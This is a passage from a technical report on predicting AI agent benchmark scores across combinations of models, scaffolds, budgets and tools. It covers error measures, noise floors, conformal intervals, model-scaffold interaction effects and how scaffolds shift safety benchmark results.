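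To imitate later releases, the evaluator splits results by date. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a compilation in which Wu and colleagues sorted about 4,400 models by date and treated the earlier half as historical data. Ndzomga instead predicted each new agent's results from those of all agents submitted before it. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had 50 agents at launch and gained 51 over the next three and a half months, including 17 types of scaffold that were absent from the first group. A split by date therefore changes models and scaffolds together, which is realistic but prevents the evaluator from telling which of the two caused the errors.

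### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Which attempts will succeed? | AUC |
| What will this configuration score? | Mean absolute error, in percentage points |
| Which configuration is better? | Rank correlation |
| Do predictions of 70% come true 70% of the time? | Calibration |
| How far off could the prediction be? | Interval coverage and width |

AUC can be high even if every configuration's predicted score is wrong, because it mostly measures how well the surrogate predicts which tasks are hard. R², the share of variance explained, has a similar weakness. It equals 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the actual scores. If errors are typically 5 points, R² is 0.75 when the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and zero when they have a standard deviation of 5. In the random split by Ye and colleagues, errors were typically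 just under 5 points, so an R² of 95% implies a standard deviation of about 22 points. Much of that spread probably came from differences between tasks. A company comparing configurations on one benchmark should calculate R² on that benchmark alone.

Kendall's τ is the easiest measure to interpret for rankings. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that the surrogate puts in the right order is (τ + 1) / 2, so a τ of 0.80 means that 90% of pairs are in the right order.

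Ndzomga's results show that a surrogate can rank agents well even when it predicts their scores poorly. For the best method of choosing tasks, R² was 0.90 with one agent hidden at a time and 0.65 with a whole scaffold hidden. It was lowest, at 0.54, for random splits, perhaps because most of the benchmarks had only three to eight agents in each test set. Rank correlations across all the hold-out tests stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. On Online Mind2Web, a web navigation benchmark, R² was below zero for new scaffolds, so predicting the average score for every agent would have been more accurate, but the rank correlation was still above 0.90.

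These rankings used results from the agents being ranked, which a surrogate would not have for untested configurations. Ndzomga's preferred method runs each new agent on 30% to 56% of the tasks, and those results also count towards the full score, so some agreement is guaranteed. The rankings also don't show that the best model in one scaffold will be the best in another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* measured how similar the rankings of models are across scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimate was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, with a 95% range from 0.004 to 0.577.

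Calibration matters when a decision depends on a probability. To check it, the evaluator groups attempts by predicted chance of success and compares each group's average prediction with its success rate. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. It reflects both calibration and how well the predictions separate successes from failures. Lower scores are better, and a constant prediction of 50% scores 0.25.

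Coverage is the share of actual scores that fall inside their predicted intervals. An interval from 0% to 100% always covers the score, so evaluators also need to measure width. The interval score combines the two. For a 95% interval, it is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the actual score falls outside the interval. An interval from 50% to 70% scores 20 if the actual score is 65%, and 100 if it is 72%. With 40 hidden configurations, measured coverage has a standard error of almost 5 points when the true coverage is 90%, so measured coverage of 85% would not be strong evidence that the intervals are too narrow.

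### Simple baselines

A surrogate should beat three predictions that take almost no work:

- The task average predicts each task from the share of tested configurations that solved it. It gives every configuration the same total score, so it cannot help to choose between them.
- The component average takes the mean score of each component across its other tests, then averages those means.
- The nearest tested configuration is the one that shares the most settings. The evaluator should fix a rule for ties in advance, such as preferring the same model.

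Suppose the company has only the first three rows of the earlier table and no results for B in Y. A later direct test of B in Y gives 70%.

| Predictor | Prediction for B in Y | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Task average | 62% | 8 points |
| Component average | 67.5% | 2.5 points |
| Nearest tested configuration (B in X) | 75% | 5 points |
| Additive model | 82% | 12 points |

All three baselines beat the additive model here because B and Y work badly together. One configuration is weak evidence, so the company should compare average errors over all its hidden configurations.

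In the random split on BIG-bench, however, decision trees and the neural network beat both an additive baseline and nearest-neighbour methods by a large margin. Ye and colleagues suggest that the simpler methods lost information, for example by using a model's size only as a label.

### The noise floor

The direct tests that serve as the correct answers also contain chance variation. If a configuration attempts T tasks with success probability p, its score has a standard error of

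√[p × (1 − p) / T].

With 63 tasks and a 50% success rate, the standard error of the measured success rate is √(0.25 / 63), or 6.3 points. For errors that follow a bell curve, the mean absolute error is about 0.80 times the standard error. Even a perfect predictor that always gives the true 50% would therefore have a mean absolute error of about 5 points. With 500 tasks, its mean absolute error would be 1.8 points.

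The 5-point floor applies if each configuration gets a fresh sample of tasks, or if every task has a 50% chance of success. The floor is lower if every configuration attempts the same 63 tasks and the surrogate accounts for their difficulty, because only the variation between repeated attempts remains. If that variance is 0.09, as in the earlier budget example, the floor is about 3 points. An error well below the floor suggests that information has leaked from the hidden tests.

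The evaluator can subtract the noise variance from the mean squared error. If the root mean squared error is 8 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 6.3, the surrogate's own error is √(8² − 6.3²), or about 4.9 points. Noise also limits the correlation between predicted and measured scores. If the true scores of the hidden configurations have a standard deviation of 5 points, even a perfect predictor would have a correlation of only about 0.62 with the scores measured on 63 tasks.

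In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet attempted 15 customer service tasks in each of four scaffolds and scored between 53% and 73%. A second, identical run in the best scaffold scored 87%. That 13.3-point difference amounts to only two tasks, but it is two-thirds of the spread across scaffolds. A surrogate trained on such scores could treat chance variation as a scaffold effect, and a test against similar scores could not reveal the mistake.

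### When new models are stronger than the old ones

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) is the most thorough critical study. It tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with full results for at least 84 models. The methods were given all results for some "source" models and up to 50 results for each "target" model, then estimated the target's score on the full benchmark.

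In the first test, a random 75% of the models were sources and the rest were targets. In the second, the sources were the weakest half of the models and the targets were the strongest 30%. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt ran each test 100 times. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
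| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 such regressions | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Low-rank completion | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| GP-IRT, based on item response theory | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Compared with the plain average, the regression cut the error by more than a third when the source and target models were similar, but nearly tripled it when the targets were stronger. More data barely helped. With 200 questions, the regression was still off by 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain average. One likely reason is that the regression penalises large coefficients, which pulls its predictions towards the average of the weaker source models.

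Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) was the only method that beat the plain average on stronger models. It predicts the missing answers and uses the 50 observed answers to correct the average error of those predictions. It beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but the gain was only about 13%.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt trace the failures to target models that are unlike the source models. They measure similarity by how often two models are right or wrong on the same questions, beyond what chance would produce. Two models that are each 80% accurate would agree on 68% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. For nearly every method except the plain average, errors were larger on targets less similar to the sources.

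They also conclude that a plain average over twice as many questions beats every method, even among similar models. Their overall averages do not support this. The plain average was off by 3.3 points with 100 questions, while the best method was off by 2.7 with 50.

The company's problem differs from this one because its surrogate has no direct results for the configuration it predicts. But new combinations of its five tested models should mostly resemble the first test, while a new model stronger than all five resembles the second. To prepare for a stronger model, the company should hide its strongest model's results from the surrogate and predict them from the other four models' results. Hiding a model of average strength instead would make the surrogate look safer to rely on than it is.

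### Methods that did better

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, improved on the regression in two ways. They chose questions whose results are closely related to the total score but overlap little with one another, and they let the regression weight pairs of questions as well as single ones. With 30 source models and 5% of the questions, their method had smaller errors and better rankings than earlier methods, including the regressions that Zhang, Dorner and Hardt had proposed as baselines. The advantage disappeared with very few source models. Like the earlier regressions, the method learns from the results of older models, so it may also become much less accurate on stronger new models.

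*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses the text of models' answers as well as their scores. Its method, PKPS, treats two models as close if they give similar answers to similar questions, even if they never answered the same question. It then fits a regression that predicts a model's score from its position among the others, so it can predict the model's score on a benchmark it has never attempted.

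| Method | Results from the target benchmark | Error, HELM (93 models) | Error, Every Eval Ever (45 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 8 questions | 9.2 points | 8.1 points |
| Low-rank completion | None | 10.5 points | 9.6 points |
| PKPS | None | 10.4 points | 7.0 points |

On Every Eval Ever, a shared store of evaluation results, PKPS without any direct results was slightly more accurate than the average score on eight questions. On HELM, it was slightly less accurate, and hardly better than low-rank completion. Running eight questions may cost less than collecting and embedding thousands of answers, although eight long agent tasks would cost more. The paper's mathematical guarantees assume that new models come from the same distribution as the old ones, so they do not cover the case in which Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found the largest errors.

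### Describing a new model by its capabilities

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested whether an evaluator can predict a new model's results by first measuring a few of its abilities. They used 1,547 attempts at customer service tasks by six models. They fitted a linear regression to five of the models and predicted the result of each attempt by the sixth, holding out each model in turn.

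The baseline inputs were the model's score on a short benchmark and three measures of the task's complexity. The researchers then added three capability scores, taken either from the model's other attempts in the simplest configuration or from a separate set of 27 test items.

| Inputs | R² | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.152 | 0.734 | 0.204 |
| Baseline and capabilities from other attempts | 0.083 | 0.715 | 0.220 |
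| Baseline and capabilities from separate tests | 0.154 | 0.744 | 0.203 |

Capabilities estimated from other attempts made all three measures worse. The separate tests improved them slightly, but Zhang, Xu and Chen did not estimate uncertainty ranges and concluded that these gains do not show a reliable advantage.

The experiment could hardly have shown a benefit from the separate capability tests. With them, each model has a benchmark score and three capability scores. Including the intercept, the regression has five coefficients to explain the differences between five training models, so it can fit those differences exactly even if the scores are irrelevant. One of the capability scores, for coordinating tools, was also close to its maximum for most models and failed the researchers' reliability check. The result is a good reason to demand evidence before adding capability features, but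 it does not show that better measurements from more models would fail. It is also weak evidence about scaffolds, because the listed inputs do not identify which of the seven configurations produced an attempt.

### Intervals and their guarantee

A single predicted score does not show how large its error is likely to be. A statistical model of how scores arise can provide an interval. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) uses one to calculate intervals for language models that nobody has evaluated, such as a larger member of a family whose smaller members have results. It draws many plausible values for the statistical model's parameters and calculates the range of scores they imply. The range is reliable only if the statistical model is roughly right. Zeng and Papailiopoulos instead estimate the reliability of each BenchPress prediction from features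 of the benchmark and the language model, and from how much different predictors disagree.

Conformal prediction needs no assumption about the shape of the errors. Suppose the company fits its surrogate to 161 of its 200 tests and uses the other 39 for calibration:

1. Predict the 39 scores and calculate the absolute errors.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. For a 90% interval, take the error in position 0.9 × (39 + 1) = 36. Suppose it is 9 points.
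4. For a new configuration, report the predicted score plus or minus 9 points.

If the new configuration is drawn in the same way as the 39, its error is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the sorted list. The error therefore has at least a 36 in 40 chance of being no larger than 9 points. This holds for any surrogate, although a poor one will have wide intervals. A 90% interval needs at least nine calibration tests.

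The coverage guarantee is an average over configurations. If 80% of them use familiar scaffolds and have 95% coverage, and the other 20% have 70% coverage, the overall coverage is still 90%. The intervals are for the score that a direct test of the same size would give, including that test's noise.

The argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration errors and the new error is equally likely. A balanced or adaptive design does not ensure this because its configurations are chosen deliberately, so the company should draw its 39 calibration tests at random from the full set of configurations it wants to predict. The guarantee also does not hold for a configuration picked because its prediction was the highest.

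Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, show how much can go wrong when only the configuration changes. They applied conformal prediction, which produces a set of answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time, to multiple-choice and classification tasks. They tested eight small models, each in 12 configurations that varied the temperature and the numerical precision of the weights.

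In one test on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, all models ran at low temperature and 4-bit precision. Average coverage was 90.2% when calibration used the same configuration. When calibration used one of the other 11 configurations, with the same models and distribution of questions, coverage averaged 63.9% and fell as low as 50.8%. On other models and benchmarks the loss was small, and coverage sometimes rose above the target, so an evaluator cannot apply a standard correction.

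Doula and Mühlhäuser also tested a cautious remedy that calibrates each configuration separately and uses the largest threshold. The company could do the same for its scaffolds. If three scaffolds need margins of 7, 9 and 15 points, it would report plus or minus 15 for all of them. This widens the intervals but protects against any mixture of the three scaffolds. It does not cover a fourth. To include a new scaffold, the company would have to run at least nine randomly chosen configurations that use it.

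## When models and scaffolds do not simply add up

An additive model assumes that changing the scaffold helps or harms every model by the same amount. Two large studies from 2026 tested this assumption by running every model in every scaffold.

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran 66 configurations. They tested five models in each of four scaffolds (OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness, PI and openJiuwen) on three benchmarks. They also ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, the scaffolds made by those models' developers. One benchmark was a set of 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, each graded pass or fail. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

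| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 | 40.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 | 39.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6.7% |
| Average | 32.4% | 31.4% | 27.9% | 34.6% | 31.6% |

Claude scores 7.9 points higher than GPT in OpenHands but 30.2 points lower in PI. An additive model cannot reproduce this reversal because it predicts the same ranking of AI models in every scaffold, whether scores are expressed as percentages, log-odds or on any other scale.

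### Hiding one result

To see how far off a surrogate would be, we can hide one of the 20 results, fit an effect for each model and each scaffold to the other 19 by least squares, and predict the hidden one. With m models and s scaffolds, the prediction is

(m × R + s × S − G) / ((m − 1) × (s − 1)),

where R is the total of the model's remaining results, S is the total of the scaffold's remaining results, and G is the total of all 19.

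Suppose GPT in PI is hidden. GPT solved 31 + 33 + 34 = 98 tasks in the other scaffolds, the other models solved 19 + 20 + 7 + 4 = 50 in PI, and the 19 results add up to 360. The prediction is

(5 × 98 + 4 × 50 − 360) / (4 × 3) = 330 / 12 = 27.5 tasks,

or 43.7%. GPT actually solved 38 tasks, or 60.3%.

| Hidden result | Predicted | Measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 in OpenHands | 39.3% | 41.3% | 2.0 points too low |
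| Claude Opus 5 in PI | 41.9% | 30.2% | 11.8 points too high |
| Kimi K3 in openJiuwen | 14.4% | 28.6% | 14.2 points too low |
| GPT-6 Astra in PI | 43.7% | 60.3% | 16.7 points too low |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenHands | 31.3% | 57.1% | 25.8 points too low |

GPT in PI is the best configuration in the grid, but an evaluator who had tested the other 19 and relied on this prediction would choose Claude in OpenHands. Fitting the effects on the log-odds scale gives slightly worse predictions for both, at 42% for GPT in PI and 27% for Claude in OpenHands.

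Across all 20 hidden results, the additive model's average error is 7.6 points. A cruder rule that ignores the scaffold and predicts each AI model's average result with the other three scaffolds has an average error of 6.2 points, so using information about the scaffold makes the predictions worse on this grid.

### How much chance could explain

Every configuration attempted the same 63 tasks, so only variation between repeated runs counts as noise. Li and colleagues counted one run per task and did not measure this variation, but the earlier noise-floor example, which also used 63 tasks, gives limits for it.

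Each score has a standard error of at most 6.3 points, or 3.8 points if repeated attempts have a variance of 0.09. The error of a hidden-cell prediction also includes noise from the other 19 results, which raises these figures by a factor of √(20/12), to 8.1 and 4.9 points.

GLM's 2-point error is well within either limit. At the upper limit, an error as large as GPT's would occur by chance in about one prediction in 20, so that result alone would not be convincing. An error as large as Claude's in OpenHands would occur by chance in only about one prediction in 700.

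The reversal needs similar caution. Claude's lead over GPT in OpenHands is only five tasks, which could easily be luck. The gap changes by 38.1 points between OpenHands and PI, about three times even the upper limit on the standard error of that change, but this is the largest of the 60 such comparisons in the grid.

The other two benchmarks, TUA-Bench (120 tasks in general terminal use) and ALE-CLI (99 tasks from professional workflows), provide a separate check on whether the interactions are only noise. If they were, a model-scaffold pair that beat the additive fit on one benchmark would have an even chance of falling below it on the next. About five of the 20 pairs would then fall on the same side of the fit on all three benchmarks, but 13 do. Claude in OpenHands and Kimi in openJiuwen beat the fit on all three. DeepSeek V4 Pro shows no such consistency in any scaffold.

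The residuals from a fit to all 20 Terminal-Bench results have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Subtracting the noise leaves an interaction of about 5 to 6 points for a typical model-scaffold pair. Evaluators need an estimate like this to set the spread of the γ terms in a hierarchical model.

### A better-measured example

In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested every combination of four models and four scaffolds, running each combination four times on every task. The study covers six benchmarks and 52,168 trajectories, which are records of individual attempts. One benchmark, LOCA-Bench, has 75 tasks with very long contexts, so each score on it is based on 300 attempts.

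MiniMax M3 solved 87.0% of these attempts in Codex, compared with 12.7% to 24.0% in the other three scaffolds. Codex also helped the other models, but they reached only 36.3% to 54.0% there. When MiniMax's Codex result is hidden, the additive model predicts 44.5% for it, 42.5 points too low. Variation between runs would typically explain at most 4 points of that gap.

The variation in a grid of scores can be split into average differences between models, average differences between scaffolds, and a remainder made up of interaction and noise. Zhang and colleagues report this split for LOCA-Bench, and the other rows come from the same calculation on Li's scores. The last two columns show average errors on hidden results.

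| Benchmark | Models | Scaffolds | Interaction and noise | Additive model's error | Error of the model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 88% | 2% | 10% | 7.6 points | 6.2 points |
| TUA-Bench | 33% | 30% | 37% | 3.9 points | 4.2 points |
| ALE-CLI | 33% | 36% | 31% | 3.6 points | 4.4 points |
| LOCA-Bench | 9% | 67% | 23% | 13.0 points | 18.6 points |

The additive model beats the cruder rule on three of the four benchmarks. It helps most on LOCA-Bench, where one scaffold is best for every model, although its errors there are also the largest.

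### Small averages and large errors

Several studies conclude that scaffolds matter less than models. In the Harbor data described earlier, model effects spanned 45 points and scaffold effects 9. Li and colleagues cite two more studies. Huang and Sun analysed ALE-Claw and found a larger spread across models than across scaffolds. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev found that pass rates changed little between scaffolds, even though the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

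Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper?*, reach the opposite conclusion from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 18 models. They first predicted scores from the benchmark and the logarithm of the price. Scaffolds then explained more of the remaining variation than models did when they added each to the regression separately.

The method favours scaffolds in two ways. Stronger models tend to cost more, so controlling for price removes part of the difference between models. Most scaffolds in the data ran on only one benchmark, so the regression can fit a separate scaffold effect for each benchmark, while each model gets one effect for all of them. Gundlach and colleagues call the work a first pass, and Claude Opus carried out the data analysis.

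These findings concern average effects, which can be small even when single pairs change a great deal. Moving from OpenHands to PI on Terminal-Bench 4 changes the number of tasks solved as follows:

- Claude Opus 5 loses 17.
- GLM-5.3 loses 6.
- Kimi K3 stays the same.
- DeepSeek V4 Pro gains 2.
- GPT-6 Astra gains 7.

The average change is a loss of 2.8 tasks, or 4.4 points, but a company that uses Claude would lose 27 points by moving to PI. Reporting only the average would make the choice of scaffold look minor. As in the Harbor data, including weak models also makes the scaffolds look less important relative to the models. Between Claude and GLM, whose averages differ by less than 2 points, the scaffold matters far more than the model.

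Rankings show the same pattern. Gundlach and colleagues found that models ranked in largely the same order across scaffolds on SciCode. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, Kendall's τ between the rankings in two scaffolds was 0.17, so only about 58% of model pairs kept their order. Some models did better in the specialist scaffold and others did worse.

The high AUC in *Agent Psychometrics* comes mostly from knowing which tasks are hard, so predictions for individual pairs could still have large errors.

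### Attempts that end properly

Zhang and colleagues calculate interaction residuals for the valid completion rate, the share of attempts that end normally and leave something the evaluator can score, whether or not the solution is correct. For three models on all six benchmarks, a total of 35,472 attempts, they compare each pair's average rate with

model average + scaffold average − overall average.

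For MiniMax in OpenCode this gives 74.3 + 88.5 − 79.0 = 83.8%. The measured rate is 91.7%, so the residual is +7.9 points.

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | PI | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | −1.2 | +7.9 | −3.4 | −3.3 |
| Kimi K2.7 | −5.1 | −3.7 | +8.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +6.3 | −4.2 | −5.3 | +3.2 |

The 95% intervals exclude zero for all twelve residuals except MiniMax in DeepAgents and Kimi in Codex. These intervals allow for the choice of tasks within the six benchmarks, but not for the choice of benchmarks.

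Each residual understates the error a surrogate would make on an unseen pair, because the averages used to calculate it include that pair's own result. In a grid of three models and four scaffolds, leaving the pair out exactly doubles the error. An additive model fitted without the result for Kimi in PI would therefore underestimate that pair's completion rate by about 17 points.

Averaging over benchmarks can also hide interactions with opposite signs. The residual for Kimi in Codex is −17.6 points on a set of 45 long SWE-bench tasks and +14.4 on LOCA-Bench, but its average across benchmarks is 0.1. A surrogate trained on one of these two benchmarks would make the wrong correction on the other. These results are less encouraging than the consistency in Li's grid, though the two studies measure different outcomes.

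A configuration can end nearly every attempt properly and still score poorly. On ClawMark, which simulates several days of office work, every attempt by Kimi in Codex ended properly, but the average score was 12.0 out of 100. In OpenCode, 88% of Kimi's attempts ended properly and the average score was 70.4. On VitaBench, which tests customer service, nearly all attempts ended properly in every configuration, but success rates still differed by up to 28 points. An evaluator who wants to predict success should therefore calculate residuals from success rates, not completion rates.

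### Why a scaffold suits one model

Li and colleagues compared trajectories in which the same model attempted the same task in different scaffolds. In ten such pairs, they examined 192 responses to a failure, such as an error message or a failed test. The model started 180 of them itself. Recovery usually depended on whether the scaffold returned the failure in a form the model could use.

**Timeouts.** PI's shell has no default time limit. In 34 runs on two benchmarks, the last command never returned, so the model received no further output. GPT-6 Astra avoids much of this risk by setting its own limits on 56% to 67% of its shell calls in PI. Kimi K3 set no limit on a task that required moving text in an image. Its command left the image editor waiting for input, and the run stayed blocked until the 40-minute deadline. In openJiuwen, Kimi made the same mistake, but the shell stopped the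 command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then found the cause and finished the task in 11 minutes.

OpenHands ends a run when the agent repeats the same failing action. This rule ended 55 runs, only one of which scored above zero. In 48 of the 55, Kimi had kept calling the file editor without the required text. Kimi avoided this mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. On one Terminal-Bench task, Kimi completed its design in OpenHands, but OpenHands stopped it before it had written any code. The same design passed in both PI and openJiuwen.

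When a model reaches its output limit in the middle of a turn, PI ends the run, while openJiuwen keeps the partial reasoning and asks the model to continue. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them scored above zero.

These findings could improve the encoding of models and scaffolds. A scaffold's default timeout, its rule for repeated errors and its response to interrupted turns are known before the first run, and a few short tests could show how often a model sets its own timeouts or makes malformed calls. A surrogate could then multiply the scaffold features by the model features, much as HM-Router's interaction term multiplies learned vectors. Neither study tested such a surrogate, and four scaffolds would be too few to train one.

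Some of the measured interaction may not last. Provider connection errors cut off turns in 25 of Kimi's 62 runs in PI on Terminal-Bench 4, and the study scored these runs as failures. A more reliable provider, or a new version of PI that retries the connection, could change Kimi's result without any change to the model. The described mechanisms concern Kimi and GPT more than Claude, so there is no specific explanation for Claude's unusually good result in OpenHands, which is the largest error in the grid.

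An audit by Zhang and colleagues shows why a plausible explanation needs checking. On ClawMark, Kimi sometimes described an action in its reasoning but then neither took it nor replied. This happened in 40.5% of its attempts in PI and never in OpenCode, where Kimi scored 58 points higher. But within PI, the affected attempts scored less than 1.3 points below the others, so these lapses cannot account for the 58-point gap.

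Using the developer's own scaffold does not guarantee a good match either. Claude got its best scores on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI in Claude Code, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it scored 7.9 points higher in OpenHands than in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra never got its best score in Codex. Most of these differences are small enough to be chance, so they neither confirm nor rule out the concern that models trained in their own scaffolds lose more performance when run in others.

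### Budgets

A surrogate that encodes the budget as one number with one coefficient treats more tokens as equally helpful to every model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption at the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, in the same scaffold on five benchmarks. The models had 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt and could submit answers repeatedly.

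| Benchmark | Usual budget | Extended budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving earlier than most of the later ones. The evidence is thin because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 FrontierMath problems, but they found a related pattern on two larger sets: newer models solved more tasks on TerminalBench and on 71 cybersecurity tasks, with the gains concentrated on the harder ones.

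Suppose a tenfold increase in budget raises an older model's success rate from 20% to 25%. An additive surrogate on the log-odds scale would predict that the same increase raises a newer model's rate from 40% to 47%. If the newer model reaches 55%, the surrogate underestimates it by 8 points, and the error would grow at larger budgets. Fitting a separate budget coefficient for each model would correct this, but requires testing each model with at least two budgets. On software engineering tasks, the small average gains from raising already large budgets suggest that one coefficient may be enough in that range.

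The benefit of a larger budget also depends on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the scaffold reported whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it did not. Both figures count an attempt as solved if any submission was correct. Deployed agents rarely have a perfectly reliable way to check their answers, so a surrogate trained on results with this feedback would overstate the benefit of extra tokens in practice.

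### Tools and skills

Liu's experiment with five agent components used one agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, so it cannot show whether a tool helps one model or scaffold more than another.

A test by Zhang and colleagues addresses that question more directly. They gave agents a library of skills (written instructions for particular kinds of work) and enlarged it from 200 skills to 900. Both libraries contained every skill the 30 tasks required, so the larger one only made the right skills harder to find.

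| Model | OpenCode, 200 skills | OpenCode, 900 skills | PI, 200 skills | PI, 900 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 93.5 | 64.1 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 84.9 | 62.9 | 95.9 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 76.1 | 50.2 | 56.2 | 76.0 |

All three models lost 22 to 29 points in OpenCode as the library grew. In PI, Kimi lost 5 points, MiniMax gained 5 and Qwen gained 20. A single coefficient for library size would average these changes and predict a moderate loss in both scaffolds. The best scaffold for MiniMax and Qwen also changed from OpenCode to PI, so a company that chose its scaffold with a small library might need to choose again as the library grows.

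### Which interactions to include

The company could add a coefficient for every pairwise interaction among its settings. Its additive model has 17 coefficients, counting the baseline and treating the budget as one number. The interactions would add 110 more, so the company would have to estimate 127 coefficients from 200 tests. Adding them could make predictions worse, as it did in Liu's experiment.

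The crossed experiments support a smaller set of interactions. Modelling how five models interact with four scaffolds takes 12 coefficients, and letting the effect of budget differ by model takes another four. The company can estimate both if its 200 tests cover all 20 model-scaffold pairs, with about ten tests for each pair spread over different budgets, prompts and tools. A fifth scaffold would add five untested pairs, and one full run for each would cost $2,000.

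## Predicting safety results across configurations

The crossed experiments described so far mostly measured how many tasks an agent solves. A company also needs to know how often each configuration gives biased, false or harmful responses, and scaffolds can change those rates too. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, once by prompting each model directly and once in each of three scaffolds:

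- ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and tool calls. Its only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt's own text.
- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the first answer, which the model may then revise once.
- Map-reduce has the model split the question into sub-questions, answer each in a separate call, and combine the answers.

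Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, and a sycophancy set for agreement with the user's stated opinion. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, and the final data contain 60,112 scored responses.

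### Small average effects

With direct prompting, 75.9% of responses were safe. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered this by 0.8 points, which is within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. The changes on individual benchmarks, in percentage points, were often larger:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
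|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

Even the near-zero effect of map-reduce on sycophancy is an average of large changes in opposite directions. The next table gives the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion. Its last column gives the map-reduce score that an additive model predicts from the other 19 results, as in the earlier hidden-result test.

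| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change | Additive prediction for map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 | 39.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 | 30.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 | 7.7% |

The additive model ranks Opus in map-reduce as the least sycophantic of the 20 configurations, but its predicted score is 20 points too high. Its prediction for Llama is 22 points too low. Each score comes from about 500 questions and has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so chance cannot explain errors this large.

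Across the whole study, the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variance in results and scaffold type only 0.5%. Both shares look small because each response is either safe or unsafe, which leaves a lot of variation between individual questions. The scaffold's 0.5% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 points between the scaffolds' average scores. Interactions between the scaffold and the benchmark, the model, or both account for another 2.8%. Together, the scaffold's average effect and its interactions have a standard deviation of about 8 points, and an additive surrogate would miss about 85% of their combined variance.

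A surrogate should also predict each benchmark separately. Gringras estimates the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% range from 0 to 0.88.

### Missing answer options

In map-reduce, most calls receive a sub-question instead of the original question. The first call writes the sub-questions, and separate calls, known as workers, each answer one. A final call receives the original question, its answer options and the workers' answers, and chooses an option.

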